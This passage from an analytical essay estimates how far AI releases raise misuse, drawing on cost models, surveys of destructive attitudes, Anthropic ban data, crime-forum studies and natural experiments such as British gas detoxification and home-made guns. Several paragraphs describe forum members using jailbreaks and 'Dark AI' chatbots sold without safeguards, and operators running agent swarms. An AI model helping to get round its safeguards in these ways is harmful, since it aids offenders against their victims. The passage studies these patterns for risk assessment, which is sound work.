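The number of added offenders depends on each group's size as well as its multiplier, so a large multiplier can still mean few people. With a million casual people and a thousand determined ones, the release would raise casual offenders from 276 to about 10,650 and determined offenders from 500 to 875. Casual offenders would go from a minority to outnumbering determined ones by about twelve to one.

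The 9,100-unit row covers the case where AI affects only a small part of the cost. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 units are for work that AI can do, and the other 9,000 come from fear of prison, physical materials and so on. A release that removes 900 of those 1,000 units cuts the AI-related part by 90 per cent but the total by only 9 per cent. The number of casual offenders rises by about a fifth, and the number of determined offenders by less than 4 per cent.

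The response to a release therefore depends on how many people are near the margin and how much of the total cost it lowers. No single elasticity, like those economists estimate for roads, would describe both groups. At a cost of 10,000 units, a further 1 per cent cut increases the number of casual offenders by about 1.9 per cent and the number of determined ones by 0.4 per cent. The result for the casual group also depends on the spread of the distribution. If the standard deviation were 3 instead of 2, the tenfold cut would multiply their number by about 6 instead of 39. Few people in this group act at the old cost, so an analyst would have almost no data to tell the two cases apart in advance.

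### Costs that add up and barriers in a row

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to estimate how far each new AI model lowers the cost of each stage of a cyberattack. The method is modelled on the measurement of inflation. Just as statisticians track the price of a basket of ordinary goods, the researchers would track the cost of a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks. They chose the attacks drawing on records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks.

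Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google to estimate how many working days and how much money each stage of thirteen major attacks would take to repeat without AI. On average, preparing the malicious software and other tools took about 36 per cent of the total, and studying the target took about 19 per cent. The last stage, in which the attacker steals or destroys something, took about 18 per cent.

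If AI cut the cost of preparing tools and studying the target by 90 per cent, the whole attack would cost about half as much. In the hypothetical casual group, that would multiply the number of offenders by about 3.4. Even this figure may be too high, because the experts priced only labour and purchases, and the same saving is a smaller share of the total deterrent for someone who also fears prison.

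Adding up costs assumes that a person can make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. A would-be hacker who can't program can sometimes pay someone who can. But someone who never gets into a company's network cannot compensate by being very good at encrypting files. When an act has several necessary steps, the chances of passing them multiply:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each term is the chance of passing a step after passing the ones before it. Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of 10, 50 and 2 per cent. One attempt in a thousand succeeds. If AI raises the 10 per cent to 90, nine in a thousand succeed, which is a large improvement for the attacker even though the 2 per cent step is as hard as ever. If that step were impossible, no improvement elsewhere would matter.

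Murray and colleagues build their scenarios from steps an attacker must complete. If a step can be passed by either of two independent routes, A and B, they calculate the attacker's chance of passing it as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). When each route works 30 per cent of the time, the attacker has a 51 per cent chance, and closing one route still leaves a 30 per cent chance. For the same reason, a stronger safeguard on one hosted model may achieve little while a comparable open model is available.

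The number of steps also affects who is likely to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More*, a study of biological risks, models a few powerful actors and many weak ones attempting a chain of steps. When the chain is long, a powerful actor is the most likely perpetrator, but as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones. Suppose an expert passes each step 95 per cent of the time and a novice half the time, and there are 100 novices for every expert. If everyone tries once, successful experts outnumber successful novices by about six to one on a ten-step task, but on a two-step task novices outnumber experts by about 28 to one. An AI system that reliably carried out eight of the ten steps would have much the same effect as shortening the chain.

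AI can also turn a barrier that would have stopped someone into a cost in money and time. A person who could never have learned to write malicious software may be able to get it for a fee and a few evenings' work. s(C) accounts for these costs, and p accounts for steps that may fail. But people who expect to fail mostly don't try, so a hopeless step reduces both s(C) and p.

### What takes the place of congestion

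Traffic on a widened road slows down as more people use it, and this eventually stops traffic from growing. When one more person downloads a model's weights, everyone else's copy runs as fast as before, so misuse stays as easy as it has become. If driving and misuse initially became easier by the same amount, misuse could therefore grow by more than traffic would. Large models do need scarce computing power, but offenders probably use so little of the world's supply that their demand hardly affects its price.

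Crowding may even help offenders. In Becker's simplest version, the number of convictions is the chance of conviction times the number of offences. If the police and courts can manage only 100 convictions a year, the chance of conviction is 10 per cent when there are 1,000 offences and 5 per cent when there are 2,000. Each new offender therefore makes the others a little safer, unlike a new driver, who slows the others down. A government can keep the chance at 10 per cent by paying for more investigators, but its spending then has to rise with the number of offences.

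Drivers can also make only one trip at a time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that once AI can run attacks entirely by itself, the number of attacks may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. One offender could then make thousands of attempts. The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study had reasons to expect fewer, since repeated attempts increase the risk of detection and require servers and other infrastructure. Those limits still apply to someone with an autonomous attacker, but that person no longer needs the time to carry out each attack.

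Competition among offenders who sell the same thing also limits misuse. *Market for Offences and the Public Enforcement of Laws* (Ehrlich, 1982) treats the frequency of a crime as a balance between supply and demand, as in a legal market. If AI makes card numbers easier to steal, more people steal them, the price of a stolen number falls, and theft stops being worthwhile for the next person. Becker remarks that in a competitive theft industry, the value of thieves' time, equipment and risk would roughly equal their victims' losses. By that reasoning, when theft takes less time, equipment or risk, new thieves enter until the easy profit is gone.

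Competition does little to protect victims in the meantime. A cheap stolen card number can do the cardholder as much damage as an expensive one. Competition also doesn't deter people who aren't motivated by money, such as the bookkeeper, who wants revenge and won't find it less satisfying because other people are carrying out attacks too.

Offenders could also run out of targets. Murphy and Stone think this is a long way off for cyberattacks. They argue that a shortage of skilled labour has limited the number of attacks, leaving many vulnerable companies that attackers have not had time to target. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. Cheaper attacks also make more targets worthwhile. A firm that would pay a $5,000 ransom becomes worth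 attacking if the cost of an attack falls from $20,000 to $500.

Defence is probably the most important limit. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack is worthwhile when

b(1 − d) > c

where b is the gain from success, d is the chance that the defender blocks the attack, and c is its cost. To make attacks unprofitable, the defender has to block more than 1 − c/b of them. If success is worth 1,000 units and an attack costs 100, blocking just over 90 per cent is enough. If AI cuts the cost to 10, the defender has to block more than 99 per cent, and so can let through only a tenth as many as before.

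Defenders can use AI too, and an estimate of harm that ignores this will be too high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets the defensive benefit to zero and lists this among its limitations. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. One argument for the attacker's advantage is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and one for the defender's is that the attacker may have to get past every layer of defence. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI will help more.

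Better defence can also change who attacks. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) presents a theoretical model of attacks on future mobile networks. In the model, development costs and the expected loss from being identified reduce an attacker's payoff. Stronger defences on the usual routes make attacks unprofitable for more of the ordinary attackers. They also make a new route more valuable to a capable attacker, and AI can lower the cost of finding one.

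Defence therefore helps to limit misuse, as congestion limits traffic, but it can respond much more slowly. A queue forms the same evening the extra cars arrive, whereas companies, according to Murphy and Stone, tend to raise their security spending sharply only after an attack on them succeeds. Misuse could rise well above its eventual level before defenders catch up, so a count taken soon after a release might overstate the lasting effect. An early count of induced traffic usually understates it.

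### Rare wishes and unequal harms

Most people in a city want to go somewhere, so many are close to using a road and would start if it were widened. The wish to do harm may be much rarer. Many people would not attack a hospital's computers even if it were free, legal and effortless, because their moral reluctance outweighs any gain. N does not include them, however easy or safe the attack becomes. The lognormal curve in the example described only people who already had the wish. Applied to a whole population, it would wrongly imply that almost everyone would attack if doing so became easy and safe enough.

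But a model on the internet is available to far more people than a road is, so even a very small share of them could be many people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this argument about mass killing. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he expects that if potentially many malicious but otherwise average people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. Transformer responds that the evidence for such warnings is limited, since nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack. Some harmful wishes are also more common than others. Far more people would cheat an insurer than start an epidemic, and the comparison with drivers is closer for the more common wishes.

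Misuses of AI also vary in how much harm they do. A traffic count is a fair measure of congestion because one car adds about as much as another, but one misuse of AI may do more damage than many thousands of others together. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk that an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The estimate multiplies six factors, including the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make the virus and the share who would try. Righetti puts the share of science and engineering graduates who would try in a given year at 0.03 per million. This doubles to 0.06 per million in a scenario where future AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, because Righetti assumes AI help can raise willingness as well as ability.

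Such wishes are so rare that almost nothing happens in most years. Righetti put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year without the AI coaching and about 1 per cent with it, if nobody takes further precautions. An epidemic might kill 2.5 million people, and the expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. A count of attacks would be unlikely to reveal the change, because even at 1 per cent a year there is a 90 per cent chance that a decade passes without an epidemic.

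The misuse formula can still handle such cases if analysts apply it to each kind of harm separately and estimate its terms one by one. The results are only as reliable as those estimates. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance with AI coaching runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and the low end equals the central estimate without AI coaching.

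## How many people want to do harm and are stopped only by access

The latent pool is the hardest part of the misuse formula to measure because its members have not done anything yet. The dismissed bookkeeper wants revenge but goes home because she fears arrest. A colleague who lost her job the same day, and would never think of damaging the firm, also goes home. A record of only what people do would not distinguish the two women.

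To count the people who would start doing harm because of a particular release, a researcher has to know who wants to do it, who is not already doing it, and who is stopped only by a barrier that the release would remove. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the assessment of misuse into whether a system can do a harmful task at all, how well it does the task, and whether people use it that way in practice. Developers can test a system's abilities before release, but Goldstein and Sastry warn that the intentions of possible offenders are much harder to establish, and that observed misuse is a skewed sample because offenders try to hide. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence from surveys, company records and criminal forums.

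### Surveys of destructive attitudes

Some psychologists have tried to directly measure the wish to destroy. *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) reports eight surveys with 10,921 Americans between 2018 and 2022. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". Average agreement in the first survey was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people rejected nearly all the statements, and a small minority agreed with many of them.

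In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put seven of these statements to 12,250 people in four countries and used a statistical method to group respondents by their pattern of answers.

| Country | High Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | Low Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 5% | 10% | 17% | 69% |
| UK | 3% | 13% | 15% | 70% |
| Canada | 10% | 8% | 16% | 66% |
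| Australia | 8% | 11% | 21% | 60% |

Rebuilders wanted to tear down institutions but had little interest in destruction for its own sake. The High Chaos group averaged about 6 out of 7 on every statement, including one about taking pleasure in natural disasters abroad.

Five per cent of American adults is roughly 13 million people, and far fewer than that carry out attacks. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and even the follow-up questions in these studies concern intentions. On a scale from 0 to 10, Americans in the High Chaos group rated their chance of joining an illegal protest in the next few years 2.8 points higher than the Low Chaos group did, while the difference in Britain was only 0.9 points. Petersen and his co-authors asked whether people might share hostile political rumours online, which takes one click.

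The scale also covers only one motive. A fraudster, for example, wants money and may be content with society as it is. A person's score can also change, since Petersen and colleagues argue that the mindset develops when people who crave status feel marginalized. The number of people with this mindset could therefore change between model releases for reasons unrelated to AI.

Careless answers are another problem. The Medium Chaos group tended to pick the midpoint on other questions too, and its American and British members tended to say that they don't take surveys seriously. Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set the group aside. Some unserious respondents probably ended up in the High Chaos group as well, where they are harder to spot.

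The Polarization Research Lab points out that most sources of error make surveys overestimate rare attitudes. If one person in a thousand holds a view, 999 people can report it by mistake and only one can fail to report it. If 2 per cent of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, half of them will say yes, and the survey will find about 1.1 per cent support, eleven times the true 0.1 per cent.

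Surveys can greatly overstate support for political violence. McCaffree and Saide's *Support for Political Violence Among Americans* found that about one in three younger adults expressed support for it. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from a democracy institute at Ohio State University, describes a survey in which an AI interviewer followed up on such answers. Most people who had said yes had misunderstood the question. Some took "force" to mean legal pressure, and others were thinking of historical struggles abroad. When interviewers ask directly about recent attacks in the United States, about 3 per cent express support. That figure measures approval of other people's violence, so the share who would commit violence themselves must be smaller.

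### Asking about a particular act

Survey questions about making sexual deepfakes, which are AI-generated images that show a real person naked or in a sexual scene, come closer to measuring a latent pool. They ask about a specific act that many respondents could carry out at home. Researchers can also vary the barrier by asking whether someone would do it if it took an evening's work, if it took one click, or if nobody could ever find out. The answers would show part of the demand curve s(C), if people know what they would do and are willing to admit it.

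Shame makes people hide such a wish, and a promise of anonymity may not reassure them. One remedy is randomised response. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual yes means, but the researcher can still work out the total. If a share π of people would make such an image, the expected share of yes answers is

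0.5 + 0.5π

so 51 per cent saying yes implies that π is 2 per cent.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on π is about 6 percentage points either way, so a result of 2 per cent is compatible with zero. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 38,000 respondents. The method also doesn't correct for respondents who answer as a joke or ignore the coin.

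A survey taken before a release cannot detect generated demand, because a pupil who honestly says no today may want to make such an image next year, after half the class has passed one around. Some pupils who say yes are not latent demand because they already use a tool to do it. The survey therefore also needs questions about past conduct.

### What an AI company sees

Company records show what people did rather than what they said they would do. When a hosted model refuses a harmful request, the company has a record of someone who wanted something harmful, tried to get it and was stopped, at least for the moment. Refusal records are probably the closest thing to direct evidence of latent demand. They leave out people who never typed the request because they knew the company was watching, and they don't show whether refused users went on to another tool.

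The published totals are much cruder than the records. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Malice did not necessarily grow tenfold, because the company may have gained users or improved its detection, and the 2026 total includes bans for breaking commercial terms or using the service from an unsupported region.

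Counting accounts is also not the same as counting people. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. Anthropic describes this as covert copying of its model. Counting bans could make that one company look like thousands of offenders. In another case, a single subscriber, who Anthropic believes is a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards.

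Some of the banned users had done nothing wrong. Of the 11.4 million, 398,000 appealed and 42,000 won. If every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal, the error rate would be 0.4 per cent. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it would be about 11 per cent, or 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is uncertain because innocent users have more reason to appeal, but many people open a new account or give up instead of appealing.

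In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, 12,614 of them from matching files against known images. A match shows that someone uploaded an existing file, but it is weak evidence of how many people wanted an AI system to make a new one.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malicious software, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The firm adds that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring by AI companies. If so, company records will miss more offenders as open models improve.

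Even a full transcript may not show what someone wants. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes five cases of working scientists whose research could have supported biological weapons, and the company did not assert that any of them meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the work was legitimate and erred on the side of caution. Such caution is reasonable when a mistake could do so much harm, but it makes the number of cases a poor measure of intent.

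### A small share of a very large number

A hypothetical hosted AI service has 500 million users, and one in 100,000 of them, or 5,000 people, wants to use it for a serious crime. A classifier flags 90 per cent of those people and one in a thousand of the innocent users. Human reviewers then clear 99 per cent of the innocent users who were flagged and uphold the flags on 90 per cent of the rest.

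| Stage | Users who intend a crime | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 5,000 | 499,995,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 4,500 | about 500,000 |
| Still flagged after review | 4,050 | about 5,000 |

If π is the share of users with criminal intent, d the share of them that the classifier catches and f the share of innocent users it flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

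which here is 0.9 per cent. After an expensive review of half a million accounts, more than half of those remaining are still innocent.

The trend in such a count is even less informative than its level. If the number of would-be criminals doubled to 10,000, the classifier would flag about 509,000 users instead of 504,500, a rise of less than 1 per cent. If the classifier flagged 1.2 innocent users per thousand instead of one, the count would rise by 100,000. If a company published only the total, readers would miss the doubling in the first case and could mistake the extra false positives in the second for a surge in would-be criminals.

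Surveys fail at this level of rarity for a different reason, which is that careless respondents can far outnumber the people who wish to do harm. If one person in 100,000 has that wish, only about one in every 100 surveys of 1,000 people would include such a person, while 20 people in each survey might answer carelessly.

### Talk and use on criminal forums

Most people who write on criminal forums already have some interest in crime, so innocent users are less of a problem there. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 373,024 posts and comments, dating from 2018 to January 2026, from nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion site on the anonymity network Tor. Only 0.3 per cent of them contained AI terms. Mentions averaged 1.4 a month before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 29 a month afterwards.

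Most of that talk about AI was far removed from the crime itself. The hacking community, where people discuss tools, produced 62 per cent of it. The communities devoted to defrauding banks and laundering money mentioned AI eight times in all. At the average rate for the nine communities, they would have mentioned it about 52 times, so their small size alone does not explain the low count. Criminals may have little use for AI at those stages, or they may discuss such work in private messages.

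In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found that talk about AI on cybercrime forums is a poor guide to its actual use. They searched a large archive of these forums for terms related to AI and found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025. Instead of only counting words, they analysed 3,203 of the threads closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

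Forum members were very interested in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safeguards. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with these tools. People who could already program used ordinary chatbots to save time, often in legitimate jobs. Beginners who wanted to attack something still relied mostly on scripts that others had written. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, whose operators already depended on automation.

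By late 2024, forum members were complaining that jailbreaks usually stopped working within days or a week. Hughes and his co-authors take this as evidence that safeguards hold beginners back. The complaints are also rare evidence of latent demand, since these people tried to do what they wanted and said what stopped them. But the complaints don't show how many would have gone on to commit a crime, because asking for a free tool takes almost no effort.

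Prices are better evidence, because buyers have to spend money. In 2023 one seller offered AI-made nude images of any woman for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Anyone who bought one thought it was worth at least the price and was unable or unwilling to make it themselves. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work.

Criminals with a profitable method have good reason not to share it, so silence on a forum may not mean that AI isn't helping them. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers of criminal tools would have advertised any gain, as they do where AI does help. Their update to July 2026 found that forum members had widely adopted Claude for general programming since January, though beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. The data end before the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared in August.

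Anthropic's September report is more alarming. As The Next Web summarises it, the report describes lone operators who broke into organisations within two or three hours and handled dozens of victims at once. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic selected its most serious cases while Hughes and colleagues studied ordinary forum members. A few people may be doing far more harm with AI even if most of those who talk about it do none.

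### Whether the people who want to do harm lack the skill

One argument for expecting a large latent pool of attackers is that few people have both the intent and the ability to do harm. Learning to break into a network takes years, and people who can do it usually have good jobs and much to lose. The angriest people may be those with the fewest prospects and the least training. Mishcon de Reya writes that the skill needed for a complete cyberattack used to stop most would-be attackers, and that this barrier is weakening. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views about propaganda and deepfakes from workshops with 43 specialists in online safety. These specialists see only the attacks that reach them, so they can't observe people who never tried.

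Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, one in 10,000 wants to shut down a hospital's computers and one in 1,000 has the skill. If the wish and the skill are unrelated, 10 people have both and 9,990 have only the wish. If skilled people are only a tenth as likely to have the wish, one person has both and 9,999 have only the wish. Because skill is so rare, the number of people held back only by lack of skill is almost the same in both cases. But there would be fewer past attackers in the second case, so a record of very few attacks would be weaker evidence of how many people want to carry one out.

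The survey evidence that such people lack skill is weak. Arceneaux and colleagues report that destructive attitudes are generally more common among people without a degree, but this pattern is clearer among the Rebuilders than in the High Chaos group. They predict that among American millennial men, 1 per cent of those without a degree fall into the High Chaos group, compared with 4 per cent of graduates. The difference is larger in the Medium Chaos group, at 25 per cent compared with 3 per cent, but many of its members may not have been answering seriously. McCaffree and Saide found that support for political violence was highest among people with graduate or professional degrees, though their survey is open to the same errors as other polls on the subject.

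The main objection is that skill is partly a sign of persistence. Someone who gives up on a programming course after a week may also give up on an attack that takes a month of failed attempts, even with a capable model's help. Arceneaux and colleagues find some evidence linking the need for chaos to low conscientiousness, the trait that includes diligence and self-control. Sundriyal and colleagues sorted the Dread communities into six stages of fraud, from getting tools to laundering money. About 91 per cent of accounts posted in only one or two stages, and the typical account among them was active for less than a day, though some people probably discard accounts to avoid identification. If only one in 50 of the 9,990 would see an attack through, about 200 people remain.

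The strength of this objection depends on how much of the work a person still has to do. A chatbot can explain each step, but the user still has to carry it out, notice mistakes and start again. An AI agent, which acts on its own over many steps, can also do the retrying, so the user may no longer need patience. Anthropic's report describes lone operators who used agents to do work that, according to the company, would have required skilled teams a year earlier. But the operators in the report included a state spy and two students who ran what the company called agent swarms, and none of them seems to have lacked persistence.

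## What happened when access changed in other fields

Surveys, company records and criminal forums give only indirect evidence of how many people would act if a barrier fell. A case in which access changed while people's wishes stayed much the same would give better evidence, because access would then explain any change in behaviour. Researchers call such a case a natural experiment if nobody arranged the change to study it. The best-studied examples come from outside AI, in public health, policing and gun sales. Two economists also ran a deliberate experiment on internet censorship in Beijing.

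### A less toxic gas supply

During the 1960s and early 1970s, the British gas industry, for commercial reasons, made household gas far less toxic. The change also removed a common means of suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) report in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that annual suicides in England and Wales fell 35 per cent, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 per cent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

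These figures allow a rough estimate of displacement, the shift of an act to another method, place or target. Gas accounted for about 2,290 suicides in 1963. Deaths by all other methods then rose by about 265, or 12 per cent of that number. This estimate assumes that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. If everyone at risk had turned to another method, total suicides would have stayed near 5,700.

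An earlier study, *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976), examined suicides in England and Wales and in Scotland between 1960 and 1971. Suicides involving gas fell in every age and sex group as the gas supply became less toxic. Kreitman thought the lower toxicity had probably caused the fall, and doubted that better psychiatric services or voluntary organisations could have produced such a pattern. But suicides by other methods generally rose, steeply in some groups, and in certain groups the rise seemed to offset part of the fall. These results suggest that some people switched methods, although Clarke and Mayhew presented the case as the clearest demonstration yet that blocking an opportunity does not cause such displacement, even for deeply motivated acts.

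The distress behind suicide probably did not lessen in Britain while domestic gas was being detoxified. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* points out that unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, and that rising unemployment in Britain had previously gone with more suicides. Between 1955 and 1980, suicides that did not involve gas had a correlation of 0.88 with unemployment, so some of the rise in those suicides may have come from the economy and not from people switching from gas. Kreitman and Platt warn that the link with unemployment is complex and probably indirect.

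The case implies that many of the deaths depended on easy access, even though suicide is such a serious act. A likely reason is that suicidal crises often pass and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide, so even a temporary barrier can prevent a death rather than just delay it.

### Whether offenders go elsewhere

Burglars and fraudsters usually want money, and making one crime harder doesn't remove that motive. If a shop installs better locks, a burglar could break into the one next door, a shift known as displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier. Two reviewers independently recorded each instance in which an evaluation had checked for displacement or for its opposite, diffusion of benefit, in which crime also falls beyond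 the places or offences that the measure covers. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the results by type.

| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
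| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26 per cent is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, not the share of blocked crimes that happened elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers could compare displaced crime with prevented crime in 13 of the evaluations, and on average less was displaced than prevented. In earlier reviews, Eck and Hesseling also found that displacement is usually limited. Eck found little or none in 91 per cent of 33 studies, and Hesseling found none in 40 per cent of 55.

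Nearly half of the checks concerned place, which matters little to someone attacking over the internet. For AI, the more relevant question is whether a person who loses one tool picks up another. Only 49 checks concerned a change of method, and even if those checks were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 36 per cent.

Displacement can also go unnoticed. The guide gives the example of offenders who move to another police area or switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Similarly, when police close a website that sells cyberattacks, its customers may turn to a seller that nobody is watching.

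Whether offenders adapt when a crime becomes harder depends largely on who they are. According to the guide, career criminals are more likely than opportunists to look for another target or learn another technique, and people who steal to pay for drugs tend to turn to other crimes that bring in money. Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know. After the police closed streets and stepped up patrols in a London prostitution area, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had worked there only because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave up prostitution when it became harder. After Sweden cut cheque fraud with new identity checks, evaluators found no matching rise in other crimes they considered likely substitutes.

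If people stop committing a crime when it becomes slightly harder, they were only just willing to commit it, and others like them might start when it becomes slightly easier. The reviews therefore suggest that ordinary crime has a sizeable pool of latent offenders. But people who stop when a crime gets harder are uncertain evidence that others would start when it gets easier, because someone who has never cashed a forged cheque may lack the contacts and habits of someone who has just given it up.

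### Guns sold as kits

The spread of home-assembled guns in the United States is closer to an open-weight release, because access became easier and the guns could change hands without a record. American law bars some people from owning guns, and licensed dealers must run background checks on their customers. A person could avoid the check by ordering a kit of parts and finishing the gun at home. *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*, from ATF, the federal agency that regulates guns, states that online parts and instructions made it easier for barred people to make guns without records or background checks.

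Police can ask ATF to trace guns they recover. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports that traces of suspected home-made guns rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023, a seventeenfold increase. The total includes both 3D-printed guns and conversion devices, which are small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. Excluding the conversion devices changes the trend in the last year.

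| Year | All home-made guns and devices traced | Conversion devices | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The total barely changed between 2022 and 2023, but the count without conversion devices fell by 11 per cent. The fall may be an early effect of a federal rule that restricted some kits by treating them as firearms from August 2022. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025).

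ATF attributes the earlier rise both to more home-made guns and to greater awareness among the country's roughly 700,000 police officers, whom it has been training to recognise them. If, hypothetically, police identified and reported a fifth of the home-made guns they found in 2017 and four-fifths in 2023, the number they found would have grown about fourfold instead of seventeenfold. ATF also thinks that police still hold many home-made guns they have never submitted, so the counts can be too low in every year and still exaggerate the growth.

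A traced gun wasn't necessarily used to hurt anyone. Asher (2026), in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, notes that police send in guns for many reasons, including having found one, and that almost 10 per cent of all traced guns are linked to a violent crime. ATF links the 92,702 home-made guns and devices traced between 2017 and 2023 to about 5,800 homicides and other violent offences, or roughly 6 per cent.

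The counts also can't separate latent from diverted demand. Everytown (2026), a group that campaigns for gun control, puts home-made guns at 4 per cent of the crime guns traced in those years. Without kits, many of their owners could have found another gun, since ATF records more than a million guns reported stolen between 2017 and 2021. Latent demand is most plausible among people with few other ways to get a gun. Where police knew the holder's age, under-18s made up 3.8 per cent of holders from 2017 to 2021 and 6.0 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Some of these teenagers may have had no other source, but nobody has established how many.

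Laws that made gun kits harder to get may have led some buyers to 3D-print guns instead. Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, reports that New York police seized 10 home-made guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025. By 10 August of each year, they had seized 304 in 2024, 168 in 2025 and 199 in 2026. The police credit the decline since 2024 to new laws, lawsuits against sellers and enforcement, but say they are finding more 3D-printed guns. Printing may instead have spread because it became easier.

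### Free access in Beijing

Seizures and death rates show what people did after access changed, but researchers have to guess what those people wanted before. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, came closer to separating the effects of access and desire by giving people access and then trying to change what some of them wanted.

In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, without mentioning censorship in the invitation. Of these, 331 already used a tool to get round China's internet filters. The researchers divided the other 1,476 at random into four groups:

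- 185 received nothing.
- 328 received encouragement to read foreign news but no tool to reach the blocked sites.
- 313 received a tool free for 18 months.
- 650 received both the tool and the encouragement.

The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. The students knew that it recorded which foreign sites they visited.

Only 55 per cent of the students who received just the tool activated it, despite repeated reminders. Chen and Yang could rule out general laziness as the main reason the rest did not, because they had also given 100 students a free account with a Chinese video service, and 86 per cent of them activated it within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the anti-censorship tool hardly used it, and fewer than 5 per cent of the active users regularly read foreign news. So out of every 100 students who received the tool alone, about 40 used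 it actively and no more than two became regular readers of foreign news.

The same students also wanted other things the filters blocked. Active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including 17 on Google's services and 9 on YouTube. Free access thus revealed some latent demand for search and video but almost none for news. Fear of the authorities does not seem to explain the difference. Most students used the tool to view pornography at least once, even though they knew it kept a log, and paying students a few dollars was later enough to get them to read political news.

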